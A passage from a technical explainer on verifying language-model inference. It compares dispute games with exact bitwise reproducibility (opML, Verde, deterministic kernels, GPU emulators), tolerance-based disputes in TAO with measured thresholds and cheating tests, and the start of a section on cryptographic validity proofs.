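Conway and colleagues dealt with rounding in opML by using fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. With a scale of 1,000, for example, the computer stores 1.234 as 1234. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so the cores can divide a sum in any way. The model loses a little accuracy when developers convert it to this format. opML also uses a software library that performs each floating-point operation with the same rounding on every machine. The program still has to fix the order of the operations, because the library doesn't.

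Conway and colleagues compile the same source code twice, because the operator needs a fast way to run the model and the referee needs a simple one. One version runs natively and can use a GPU. The other consists of instructions for a small virtual machine that simulates a MIPS processor. An Ethereum smart contract can carry out any single instruction.

In opML's first design, the parties bisected over virtual machine instructions throughout the dispute. This worked for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits but was impractical for a language model, because both parties would have had to run the whole model in the simulated processor, without a GPU. That processor can address only 4 GB of memory, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model took up about 26 GB. The later design splits the search into two stages.

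1. The parties run the model natively and bisect over the nodes of its graph. They end at a tensor operation whose inputs they agree on and whose result they dispute.
2. They set up a fresh virtual machine with the program for that operation and the Merkle root of the agreed state. The machine fetches weights only as it needs them, so it never has to hold the whole model. Building this starting state on Ethereum would cost too much, so the contract checks a cryptographic proof that it is correct.
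3. They bisect over the machine's instructions until they disagree about a single one. A Merkle proof ties the machine's final output to the result each party claimed in the first search, so neither can switch to a different result.
4. The contract carries out that instruction and compares the new Merkle root with the parties' claims.

Splitting the search lets the parties simulate only one node and use GPUs for the rest. It doesn't reduce the number of rounds. For a graph of 1,000 nodes with a billion instructions each, the search over nodes takes 10 rounds and the search within the disputed node takes 30, the same total as a single search over all trillion instructions.

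The design relies on the native and virtual machine versions agreeing to the last bit. If they differ, an honest operator can enter the second search with a result it cannot defend. Conway and colleagues' published matrix multiplication code uses integers in both versions, which largely removes this risk for the heaviest operation. The second search closely resembles BitVMX's search over a processor's trace, so Bitcoin could in principle referee it, although Conway and colleagues built theirs for Ethereum.

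*opML is All You Need*, by Conway and Yao, reports that an entire dispute using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA finished within 20 minutes on an ordinary PC without a GPU, over a local Ethereum test network. They also put a 13-billion-parameter Llama online for public use, but gave no dispute time for it. Llama 2 took two minutes to write the closing paragraph of their post on the PC's processor. They proposed a challenge window of less than 10 minutes, compared with the seven days typical for an optimistic rollup.

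These demonstrations, from the time of Llama 2, show that a dispute over a language model can run to the end when both sides cooperate. Conway and Yao presented opML as an interim method until they could launch cryptographic proofs of inference. A reader of their post pointed out that an operator could escape a challenge by publishing only the Merkle root of its input and withholding the input. Conway and Yao replied that a separate system would have to make the data available.

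### Verde and the referee's three cases

Verde, from the company Gensyn, also searches the graph, but its referee runs the disputed tensor operation itself, so the parties need no simulated processor. The work closest to Verde, according to Arun and colleagues, is Agatha, a 2021 system by Zheng and colleagues that used a smart contract to settle disputes over neural network inference. Conway and colleagues, who built a competing system, write that Agatha handled only the network's calculations, not the surrounding program, and that its code was not public. Verde extends Agatha's approach to training, in which a network repeatedly adjusts its weights.

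The parties first look for the step where their results diverge. In training, a step is one update of the weights. Arun and colleagues say the method extends directly to inference, where a step would naturally be one pass through the graph, which generates one token. Each party saves its state at regular points and sends the referee the hashes. The referee finds the first pair that differs, and the parties rerun only the interval before it, saving their state more often. They repeat this until the interval is a single step.

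Saving more often reduces the rerunning but takes more storage. With 20 saved points at each level, the parties rerun less than 6% of the original work:

1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19

With 100 points, the share falls to about 1%, but saving Llama-8B's weights at each one during training takes several terabytes. Inference doesn't change the weights, so it would need far less storage.

The parties then search that step for the first tensor operation on which they disagree. For every operation, each party has a record of what the operation does, which other operations it is connected to, and the hashes of its input and output tensors. Each party already sent the Merkle root of its records in the first search, so it cannot now present different ones. The referee finds the first record on which the parties differ and asks both to reveal it.

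- The records name different operations or connections. The referee knows the model's graph and can see which record matches it.
- The records have different hashes for an input. If the input is a weight, the honest party can prove with a Merkle path that it belongs to the agreed starting state. If the input came from an earlier operation, the parties already agree on that operation's record, and the referee looks up the hash of its output there.
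- The inputs match but the outputs differ. The referee obtains the input tensors and runs the operation, or has the parties divide it into smaller operations and continue the search.

An operator that used a smaller model and recorded it truthfully would lose because the graph is wrong, and one that used coarser weights would lose because the weights' hashes don't match. The referee has to do arithmetic only if the operator recorded the correct graph and weights but kept its false results, in which case the outputs would not follow from the inputs. The referee can establish this only if its own result matches the honest party's bit for bit. Arun and colleagues therefore needed bitwise reproducible tensor operations, which produce exactly the same bits every time they are rerun, on any hardware.

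### RepOps and its overhead

RepOps is a library designed to give the same bits on different chips. To multiply two matrices, it computes many entries in parallel but always adds up the terms of each entry in the same order. It also replaces functions such as the exponential and the cosine with reproducible versions. The approach comes from *RepDL*, an open-source Microsoft library that enforces correct rounding and a fixed order of operations.

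Fixing the order of operations leaves part of a GPU idle, especially when the matrices are small. Arun and colleagues measured how much slower RepOps is than the ordinary routines in PyTorch, a machine learning framework.

| Model | GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
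| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |

These figures understate the slowdown relative to commercial serving, because both sides of the comparison use FP32 (32 bits per number), whereas providers commonly use 16 bits or fewer. Reading the weights usually limits how fast a GPU generates text, so 32-bit weights alone roughly double the time. Compared with ordinary 16-bit serving, the slowdown for Llama-8B with RepOps would probably be closer to fourfold than twofold.

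The 2025 version also required FP32, because fewer chips follow the standard for 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. It guaranteed bit-for-bit identical results only when each party ran the model on a single GPU, which rules out the largest models. Arun and colleagues left a smart contract referee for future work because Ethereum's virtual machine has no floating-point arithmetic. Their design therefore suited a client who referees the dispute on an ordinary computer, but it was not ready for any base layer, including Bitcoin.

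In another approach, published by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh in 2024, the operator computes in 64 bits, rounds the results to 32, and logs the borderline cases so that a challenger can round them the same way. According to Arun and colleagues, training GPT-2 took only 20% to 40% longer, but each training step produced 18 MB of log. The method also assumes that rounding errors never spread beyond the extra digits.

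### Cheaper determinism on one type of GPU

Since September 2025, developers have greatly reduced the overhead of getting the same bits on a single type of GPU. Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests share the batch. It only had to replace the kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication, and attention, which relates each token to the ones before it. An ordinary attention kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250 on one run and divide them differently on the next. The new kernel always splits them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

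Generating 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B took Thinking Machines 42 seconds instead of 26, which is 62% longer. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, soon adopted the kernels, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of SGLang's version at about 34%. vLLM, another widely used serving program, has a similar deterministic mode.

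Other measurements show much larger slowdowns. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needs determinism forces its whole batch onto the slower kernels. In one test, this cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) finds that individual kernels run 2.1 to 5.6 times slower for normalization and similar operations, and up to 36 times slower for matrix multiplication. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using batch-invariant kernels throughout the company's training and inference software with minimal overhead.

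Engineering effort probably explains this gap. As *LLM-42* points out, fast batch-invariant kernels require extensive work for each model and type of chip, and DeepSeek did that work for its own models. Providers that cannot do the same have other options. In *LLM-42*, the server generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, checks them afterwards in a batch of fixed shape, and goes back if the results differ. In *CoRun*, the server pads batches to a fixed shape, because most ordinary kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch's shape stays the same.

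Developers also want determinism for reasons unrelated to disputes. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers and another trains the model on them, and rounding differences between the two can disrupt training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes making the two programs agree bit for bit. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) does the same for another training program and was tested on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. A company that already runs its models deterministically to improve training could offer exact disputes at little extra cost.

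Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, report the smallest measured overhead, 1.8% for a complete inference on H100s. They fix the type of GPU, the driver and all the software, and use kernels that always add in the same order. Every result matched across 10,000 runs on two machines. Outputs from an A100 and an H100 never matched, so a challenger must have the same type of GPU as the operator.

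EigenAI uses exact results but not the dispute game. When someone challenges an answer, a committee reruns the whole request inside secure hardware, and each member votes on whether the bytes match the original answer. The answer stands only if at least two-thirds of the committee confirm it. If slightly more than a third of the members lie, they can convict an honest operator, which is impossible when the referee checks the disputed step itself. Alves and colleagues assume that honest members hold at least two-thirds of the money staked by the committee.

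### The same bits on different GPUs

A dispute system open to anyone needs honest parties to agree on the result even when they use different chips. Most work on batch invariance does not attempt this. *Vosti* (2026), for example, applies formal verification to deterministic inference, but its guarantee covers only one fixed deployment.

Cooper and colleagues try to get identical results on different GPUs with ReproFuse, which does its arithmetic outside the tensor cores. It reads 16-bit weights, expands them to 32 bits inside the chip, and adds with standard instructions that give the same bits on every generation of GPU. The order of the additions depends only on the shape of the matrices. The multiplications by the model's weights, which make up most of the computation, were identical on the A100, L40S and H100. The final text matched across all three GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model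 and test, and in the twelfth, the output for one problem differed by a single token. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that also computes in 32 bits but leaves the order of additions to NVIDIA's library.

The parties in a dispute game compare intermediate tensors as well as text, so both must match. ReproFuse does not yet fix the order of additions in attention, and the H100 computes slightly different values there. When Cooper and colleagues compared an H100 with the other GPUs, the score gap between the top two tokens was bit-identical at only 9.6% of positions. Suppose a dishonest operator with an H100 falsified a later step and an honest challenger with an A100 objected. The search would stop at the first difference, which could be a harmless one in attention, and the ruling would depend on whose GPU the referee's arithmetic matched. An exact game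 therefore needs every tensor operation to be reproducible, not only the compute-heavy ones.

Gensyn promises that the successor to its 2025 software, the *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, will produce the same bits on all supported hardware, including NVIDIA GPUs and Apple's chips. REE also removes some of the old limits. It uses a 16-bit format by default on Apple's chips, has an experimental mode for quantized models on the H100, and since April 2026 can divide a model of up to 72 billion parameters among several GPUs. Gensyn said at the time that it had cut the overhead of reproducible runs threefold. That cannot be compared directly with the 98% for Llama-8B, because the company had also sped up its ordinary mode.

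*Introducing REE* (Ortega, Decker and Boneville) explains that each run produces a receipt that ties the output to the model, the prompt and the settings. To verify the receipt, someone reruns the whole job and checks that the output matches. Verde's search could reduce the referee's part of that work to one tensor operation. But some receipts from earlier versions may not reproduce under version 0.8.0, so challengers may have to keep old versions of the software. Part of REE is also proprietary, so challengers would be relying on code they cannot inspect to decide whether someone cheated.

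How an operator divides a model among GPUs also affects the result. If each GPU handles different layers and passes its results to the next, each sum is computed on a single GPU. Cankaya got bit-identical results this way on one, two and four A100s. If the GPUs split individual sums between them, as they often do for speed, the order of additions depends on the number of GPUs. The operator then has to record how it divided the model so that challengers can divide it the same way.

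Cankaya proposes such records as a general solution that needs no special kernels. The operator records the GPU type, the exact weights, the arrangement of the GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each pass through the model. With these fixed, unmodified vLLM produced identical results in repeated runs at 16 bits and in most lower-precision formats. The exceptions came from a few kernels for integer-quantized weights in which cores add their results in whatever order they finish. Switching kernels fixed this for Qwen 3 8B. Low precision therefore doesn't in itself prevent exact results, and the operator can run at full speed.

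A challenger may not need the operator's type of GPU either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding step of an A100, L40, L40S or H100. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Running a large model this way would be slow, and Cankaya intends the emulator for random audits. It would also suit Verde's referee, who has to run only one tensor operation. Together, the two methods could let a client with only an ordinary computer settle a dispute about work done on a GPU.

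The emulator is still limited to NVIDIA's chips and to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Most of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya expects the method to extend to them, since they need no new kinds of arithmetic. The emulator also does not yet cover some proprietary kernels that NVIDIA's library uses for short texts on the H100.

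### When an exact rule punishes honest operators

An exact rule penalizes accidental and deliberate errors equally. Alves and colleagues found that faulty memory chips made some of their runs differ until they turned on error correction. An operator with such a fault would rightly lose a dispute over its wrong result, but it would lose the same deposit as one that had swapped the model on purpose.

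The methods are also further along for text than for images. *Reproducible by Seed?* (November 2026) finds that the same prompt and seed can produce different images depending on the batch, and reports no known tested equivalent of batch-invariant kernels for image models.

For language models, the case for disputing exact results is strongest when the operator can keep its hardware and software fixed, or at least record them for every request. Many providers would find this difficult because they run several types of GPU at once, replace kernels whenever faster ones appear, and may regard their software as a trade secret. Honest reruns of their answers will keep differing in the last digits, and these rounding differences would be treated as fraud in an exact dispute.

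## The case for accepting results within a tolerance

Supporters of a tolerance expect most providers to keep mixing GPUs and changing kernels, because reproducible kernels are slower and take engineering time, and few users would notice a change in the seventh digit. They conclude that the operator should win a dispute if its result is within the rounding error of an honest run, even if some bits differ.

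*Game of Coding* (2026) argues that optimistic verification breaks down for approximate computing because even honest parties get different results. This is true of the usual dispute game, where the parties compare hashes, because the search for their first disagreement would stop at a harmless difference. TAO, which Yao and colleagues presented at EuroSys in April 2026, keeps the search but has the parties measure how far apart their tensors are. It uses hashes only to commit each party to its claims.

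The tolerance is hard to choose because it must be wide enough that honest operators never lose a dispute, but narrow enough that a dishonest operator gains nothing by altering results within it.

### How a dispute runs in TAO

Before anyone uses the model, its owner publishes the Merkle roots of the weights and the graph. The owner also commits to a table of thresholds, which sets how much the result of each tensor operation may differ between honest runs. Neither party can change the table during a dispute.

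The operator then runs the model on any GPU and posts the result with its commitment. A challenger reruns the model and objects if its output differs from the operator's by more than the threshold. If there is an objection, the operator divides the list of tensor operations into N consecutive slices. For each slice, it posts hashes of the input and output tensors, along with Merkle proofs that the slice belongs to the committed model. The challenger runs the slices, measures the difference at the end of each one, and names the first slice where the difference exceeds a threshold. This means it accepts the earlier slices, and therefore the inputs to the disputed one. The operator then divides the disputed slice in the same way, and the process repeats until one tensor operation remains. With 4,096 tensor operations and eight slices per round, the disputed part shrinks to 512, 64, 8 and then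 1 operation over four rounds. Halving it each round would take twelve.

At this point the parties agree on the inputs of a single tensor operation but dispute its output. How the dispute is settled depends on the size of the error. If any number in the output is further from a reference result than the rules of floating-point arithmetic allow, the challenger demands a cryptographic proof that every number is within the limit. The operator cannot produce this proof, so it loses. If the error is within that limit but exceeds the thresholds in the owner's table, which come from measurements on real GPUs, the challenger calls for a committee. Its members rerun the operation, compare the operator's output with their own, and vote.

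The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that TAO leaves ordinary GPU execution unchanged when nobody objects. TAO's prototype uses smart contracts on an Ethereum test network as the referee, although Yao and colleagues say a trusted coordinator could do the same job. On Bitcoin, BitVM2 could in principle check the cryptographic proof and Script could count the committee's signatures, but the parties would still have to sign every possible path of the search in advance.

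### The error that arithmetic allows

The international standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754, requires a computer to round each result to the nearest number it can store. The relative error of one rounding is then at most u, the unit roundoff. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. A sum that takes k additions can be off by at most

|error| ≤ γ·Σ|x|, where γ = ku/(1 − ku)

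Here Σ|x| is the sum of the terms' absolute values. The bound holds for any order of addition, because each term goes through at most k roundings.

A sum of 4,096 terms, a typical length in a large model's matrix multiplications, takes 4,095 additions, so ku and γ are both about 0.000244, or roughly 1/4,096. If every term has magnitude about 1, Σ|x| is about 4,096 and the error can be as large as 1. With random signs, the sum would typically be around 64, so the bound allows an error of about 1.6%.

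An error that large would require nearly every rounding to go in the same direction. In practice some go up and some go down. If the roundings are independent and average out to zero, the total error grows with the square root of k, much as a random walk drifts from its starting point. For this case Yao and colleagues use a probabilistic bound, in which γ is approximately

4u√k

For 4,096 terms, this gives about 0.000015, which is 16 times smaller. The permitted error falls from 1 to about 0.06.

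For a single sum, the probabilistic bound holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. But a tensor can contain a million sums, and the formula alone would allow about 670 of them to exceed the bound by chance. One number outside the bound is enough to convict an operator, so the probabilistic bound protects honest operators less than the deterministic one does. Real rounding errors are usually far smaller than either bound, so a wrongful conviction is unlikely, but the formula does not rule it out.

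TAO has similar rules for more than 30 other kinds of tensor operation. Softmax, for example, turns scores into probabilities with a subtraction, an exponential, a sum and a division. At each step, the rule adds the new rounding error to the error carried forward from earlier steps. TAO restarts this calculation for each tensor operation, because a worst-case bound accumulated over a whole deep network would be too large to exclude any result.

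Even for a short sum, the error bound can be larger than the answer, because it depends on the size of the terms rather than the size of the sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The correct answer is 0.002. An A100 returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0. The bound allows an error of about 0.02, so both results would pass, as would many worse ones.

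Their work also casts doubt on whether the formula applies to tensor cores, which add products in groups and keep the intermediate sums in their own formats. According to Cankaya, the A100's tensor cores cut off surplus digits where the standard would round to the nearest number. This can cause twice the error of rounding, and it always pushes a number toward zero, so the errors may not average out as the probabilistic bound assumes. Yao and colleagues avoided the problem by using ordinary FP32 arithmetic and turning off the setting that lets tensor cores speed it up.

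### Thresholds measured on real GPUs

Because the arithmetic bounds are so loose, Yao and colleagues also measured how much honest runs differ. They ran each model on 50 inputs using four types of GPU: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. Comparing all six pairs of GPU types on every input gave 300 comparisons for each tensor operation. For each comparison, they calculated the absolute and relative differences between corresponding numbers in the tensors and recorded 22 percentiles of each, from the 1st to the 100th. They took the largest value at each percentile and multiplied it by a safety factor of 3.

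The table shows how the check works for one tensor operation, with invented figures in millionths.

| Percentile | Largest honest difference | Threshold | Difference in dispute | Ratio to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 99th | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| 100th | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 0.75 |

The result fails because one ratio is above 1, even though its largest single difference is acceptable. Percentiles are necessary because a tensor's shape changes with the input's length, so a separate limit for each position would not carry over to other inputs. The drawback is that the thresholds restrict how many large differences there are but not where they occur.

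The measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the arithmetic bounds for BERT-large, which classifies text, and for the language model Qwen3-8B. Most of the differences for Qwen3-8B were between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth, while the bounds were between a thousandth and a hundredth. For the image classifier ResNet-152, the measured differences were much closer to the bounds.

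Fifty inputs appear to be enough to estimate typical differences. Yao and colleagues checked how much the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles moved as they added inputs, and for nine out of ten tensor operations the change was at most 11% on any of four measures. This check is less informative about the 99th and 100th percentiles, which depend on rare values and determine how large an isolated error may be.

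Two other designs rely on thresholds. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a check on attention that treats any deviation within a calibrated tolerance as noise. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) extends the idea to workflows that chain several AI steps together. It acknowledges that a pass shows that the result is plausible by the agreed measure but does not show how the operator produced it.

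### Attempts to cheat within the limits

Yao and colleagues tested the limits by simulating an operator that knew the model, the thresholds and the search rules. The operator tried to make the model predict a different target class or token by altering intermediate results within the permitted error. They sorted the targets into five groups by how far each started behind the model's own choice. The table gives the highest success rate in any group.

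| Limit the operator had to stay within | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bounds | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Deterministic bounds | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

The attacks still failed when the researchers tripled the measured thresholds. On average, the failed attempts closed no more than about 12% of the gap to the target. But for Qwen3-8B under the probabilistic bounds, failed attempts closed up to 40% of the gap, so a somewhat better method might have succeeded more often.

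The tests of the measured thresholds used 250 inputs, each with five targets, and no attempt succeeded. If the true success rate were 1.2%, 250 failures in a row would still occur about one time in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test rules out only rates above 1.2%. Counting all 1,250 targets would lower that figure to 0.24%, but five attempts on the same input are not independent. The test still shows that the measured thresholds are better than the probabilistic bounds, because at a success rate of 2.4%, 250 failures in a row would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

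These figures apply to randomly chosen inputs and one method of attack. An operator that wants to falsify a particular answer can try other methods, and an operator that serves millions of requests can wait for a vulnerable input.

Yao and colleagues also ran 1,000 honest inputs through the full procedure and had no false alarms. By the same reasoning, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3% per forward pass (one run through the graph). A 500-token answer takes 500 passes. At that rate, if the passes were independent, more than three-quarters of honest answers of that length would set off at least one false alarm. The actual rate may be far lower, but showing that it is low enough for long answers would take a much larger test.

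### Small errors that build up

TAO limits the error in each tensor operation separately, so a chain of acceptable errors might still produce an unacceptable answer. Yao and colleagues found no sign of this in honest runs, where the differences between GPUs stayed about level from the first tensor operation to the last, apart from isolated spikes. But an operator who introduces errors deliberately can choose them to reinforce one another.

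*A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that limiting the error in each layer does not, in general, limit the error in the output. For any network of a standard type, Zamir constructs a second one that computes exactly the same function but carries a few extra values through its layers. These values are zero in an exact run, but an operator can change them slightly in the first layer without exceeding the tolerance. The later layers amplify them, and the last one adds them to the output. In a 20-layer example with weights of ordinary size, a tolerance of 0.001 is enough to move the output anywhere in its normal range. A challenger would see that the output was wrong but would find no layer outside its tolerance.

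TAO's arithmetic bounds would catch this construction. The extra values in the first layer are sums of zeros, which have no rounding error, so the bound for them is zero. Zamir's proof uses the same fixed tolerance for every value, so it does not show that an operator can defeat TAO, but nobody has proved that an operator cannot. Zamir also warns that the party who commits to a model may have built it to allow later cheating. Such a model would pass any test of its answers, and Yao and colleagues tested only well-known public models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes cryptographic proofs for sampled parts of a model, accepts Zamir's argument and calls for testing acceptance thresholds on matched honest and adversarial runs.

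The number format matters at least as much as the structure of the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system in which secure hardware reruns selected blocks of layers and compares the results within a tolerance. With BF16, a 16-bit format common in large language models, differences between honest runs were often about as large as the deliberate changes needed to alter an output, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. FP32 made the honest differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for checking inference. The paper adds that an operator would rarely have time to work out the deliberate changes while a user waits for an answer, but it treats this as a practical obstacle rather than a guarantee.

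An outside test of TAO's checks supports the same conclusion. In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the checks without the full dispute game. They found that, for two of three BF16 models with about 30 billion parameters, the checks never identified the party that had introduced harmful errors the size of honest rounding differences.

Yao and colleagues did all their tests in FP32, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, so their good results are for a format that most commercial services do not use for large models. This weakens the main argument for a tolerance, which is that providers can keep running models as they do now. A provider that has to switch to FP32 loses much of the speed it saved by not making its kernels reproducible.

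### Near-ties between tokens

A tolerance works for numbers that can differ slightly, but a language model has to choose one token at each step. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also describes. Both parties may have run the model honestly, but no numerical tolerance can reconcile the two runs after they choose different tokens.

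*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that when the program always picks the likeliest token, results are nearly perfectly reproducible in FP32 but substantially unstable in BF16. Some models are also much more sensitive to numerical differences than others. *MarginGate* (2026) measured how much a token's score changes when the server processes other requests in the same batch. Among the 50 best candidates, the largest change was typically 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B and 1.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. A change of 1.66 in one token's score makes it about five times more or less likely relative to the others.

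Yao and colleagues suggest committing to a tie-break rule in advance. When candidates are nearly tied, everyone would choose the one that comes first in a fixed order, or use a hash of public data to decide. However, honest parties can also disagree about whether there is a near-tie. Suppose the rule applies to gaps of less than 0.01. One GPU might calculate a gap of 0.0099 and another a gap of 0.0101, so the rule would apply only to the first result. The rule therefore moves the point where honest parties can disagree from a gap of 0 to a gap of 0.01.

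Alternatively, the challenger could rerun the model on the operator's own tokens and check that each one scored close enough to the best. Honest runs would then never diverge, but the operator could choose freely whenever two tokens were nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that about 1% of token choices were that close. A 500-token answer would therefore contain about five free choices, enough for 32 versions. The operator could use these choices to hide a few bits of information or influence the wording. When the program picks tokens at random, *DiFR* (2025) finds that a shared seed leaves the operator very little room to deviate.

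TAO's experiments did not test for this problem, because they ran only single forward passes and, for Qwen3-8B, predicted only one next token. For longer answers, Yao and colleagues propose a two-stage search like Verde's.

### New chips and new software

Measured thresholds are valid only for the hardware and software used in calibration. An honest operator with a new GPU or kernel may produce results outside them and lose a dispute. Yao and colleagues call this a minor limitation and suggest keeping a list of approved configurations and updating the thresholds whenever a dispute turns out to have an innocent cause. But an operator that has cheated can also blame new hardware, so somebody has to be able to distinguish cheating from a real hardware difference.

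The tolerance may need regular recalibration. Cankaya compared the sources of rounding differences and found that the number format has the greatest effect, followed by the attention kernel and then the type of GPU. Yao and colleagues calibrated across types of GPU, but a routine software update that replaces the attention kernel could shift the results more than switching to a different type of GPU would.

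TAO allows many of the changes that providers make for speed. An operator can reorder additions, divide the work differently or merge several kernels into one, since these changes affect only rounding. The operator must declare any use of coarser weights, skipped layers or approximate mathematical functions, and the changed model then counts as a separate model with its own thresholds.

The Hailo-8L, a small accelerator for edge devices, shows why separate thresholds are necessary. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) compared the chip's output with an FP32 run of the same model. The model produces embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, which are usually compared by the angle between them. To accept 99.9% of honest results, a checker would have to allow an angle of 38 degrees. Yet the chip was almost as good at its task, finding the right passage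 among its top three results 85% of the time, against 87% in FP32. A tolerance that wide would let a cheat alter the output a great deal. It is needed because a quantized run is being compared with an FP32 one, and a checker with the same type of chip could use a much narrower limit.

### What a dispute costs

Yao and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 100 text samples and measured 0.3% extra latency when nobody objects to the result. This is the slowdown from turning on PyTorch's deterministic settings in FP32, and it excludes the slowdown from using FP32 instead of a 16-bit format.

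They also measured complete disputes in which the parties halved the graph in each round.

| | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Stable Diffusion v1-5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 11 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Ethereum gas, millions | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.07 | 2.16 |
| Challenger's work, in forward passes | 0.50–1.06 | 0.51–1.05 | 0.39–1.24 | 0.46–1.00 |

During the dispute, the challenger does about one forward pass of work because it runs half the model, then half of the disputed half, and so on. The exact amount depends on where the heavy tensor operations are in the list. The challenger has already run the whole model once to find the error, so its total is between 1.39 and 2.24 passes.

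Dividing the graph into more slices per round shortens the search. For BERT-large, using 12 slices reduced the search from about 11 rounds to 3, and Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12. Their timings exclude network delays, which would lengthen every round. For a 500-token answer, finding the disputed token by halving would take about nine more rounds.

Gas is Ethereum's unit of computing work, and a simple payment uses 21,000. A dispute therefore costs about as much as 100 payments, which is affordable if disputes are rare. The operator also has to post a commitment for every answer, which uses about 226,000 gas, as much as nearly 11 payments. For a chat service with millions of short answers a day, this cost would matter far more than the occasional dispute. The operator could reduce it by committing to many answers with a single Merkle root.

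### Who makes the final ruling

The measured thresholds stopped every attack in the tests, but they are applied only through the committee's vote, and Yao and colleagues assume that most members are honest. Refereed delegation needs only one honest party, whereas a dishonest majority on TAO's committee can clear a cheat or convict an honest operator. If a fifth of the pool were dishonest, a randomly chosen committee of seven would have a dishonest majority about 3% of the time. Larger committees reduce the risk, and members need little computing power because they rerun only one tensor operation. Without a committee, only the arithmetic bounds remain, and some attacks on Qwen3-8B stayed within them.

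Exact emulation could replace the vote. Badash and colleagues object that tolerances lack formal guarantees against an operator that exploits them. Their system, Hawkeye, reproduces a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, as Cankaya's emulator does, though Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication. It matched the GPU's results bit for bit in all their tests, which covered three GPU generations, three number formats and 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. If the operator's commitment named its GPU and kernels, a referee could check the disputed tensor operation exactly.

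The parties could then use a tolerance to find the disputed step, even if they ran the model on different types of GPU, and an exact check to rule on it. This would remove the need for an honest majority and would also work for 16-bit formats. It would not help against small deliberate errors, because the search skips any difference within the thresholds. To find them, a challenger would have to reproduce the operator's entire run bit for bit, using records like the ones Cankaya proposes.

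## The case for proving each answer cryptographically

A dispute game protects users only if someone with the model's weights reruns the model and objects in time. A validity proof needs no challenger, deposit or challenge window. The user checks the proof on an ordinary computer, and a false answer fails the check even if everyone else colludes with the operator. Solberg (2026) adds in *Sable* that anyone can check such a proof at any later time without the weights.

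Many proof systems are also zero-knowledge, so whoever checks a proof learns only that the statement is true. A company can publish a commitment to its weights, keep them secret, and prove each answer against the commitment. Users could then check closed models, which outsiders cannot challenge in a dispute game. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. It also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

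The main objection is the amount of computation that proving takes. Until recently, this ruled out proofs for large models in everyday use.

### Turning the model into integer arithmetic

A proof system works with equations in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results that reach p wrap around, so if p is 97, 60 + 50 = 13. Floating-point numbers do not fit into this arithmetic, so developers first convert the weights and intermediate values to integers with agreed scales, much as opML does.

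A dishonest operator can exploit wrapping around, because an equation can hold in the field and still be false for ordinary integers. Older systems such as zkLLM, published in 2024, used primes of about 256 bits, which are too large for any intermediate value to reach. But a computer needs several operations to multiply two numbers of that size. Solberg uses a prime just under 2³¹, so each number fits in a single machine word, and rules out wrapping by deriving a limit on the values at every step. For instance, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach at most 2²⁹.

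The operator runs the integer model, records every intermediate value, and commits to the record and the model's weights. It then has to show that the recorded values satisfy the model's equations. Unlike a plain Merkle root, the commitments used here let the operator prove the value of a weighted sum of all the committed numbers, with coefficients that the user picks at random.

### The sum-check protocol on a small matrix product

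Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The operator claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The user can check this claim by testing one random combination of the four entries instead of recomputing them all.

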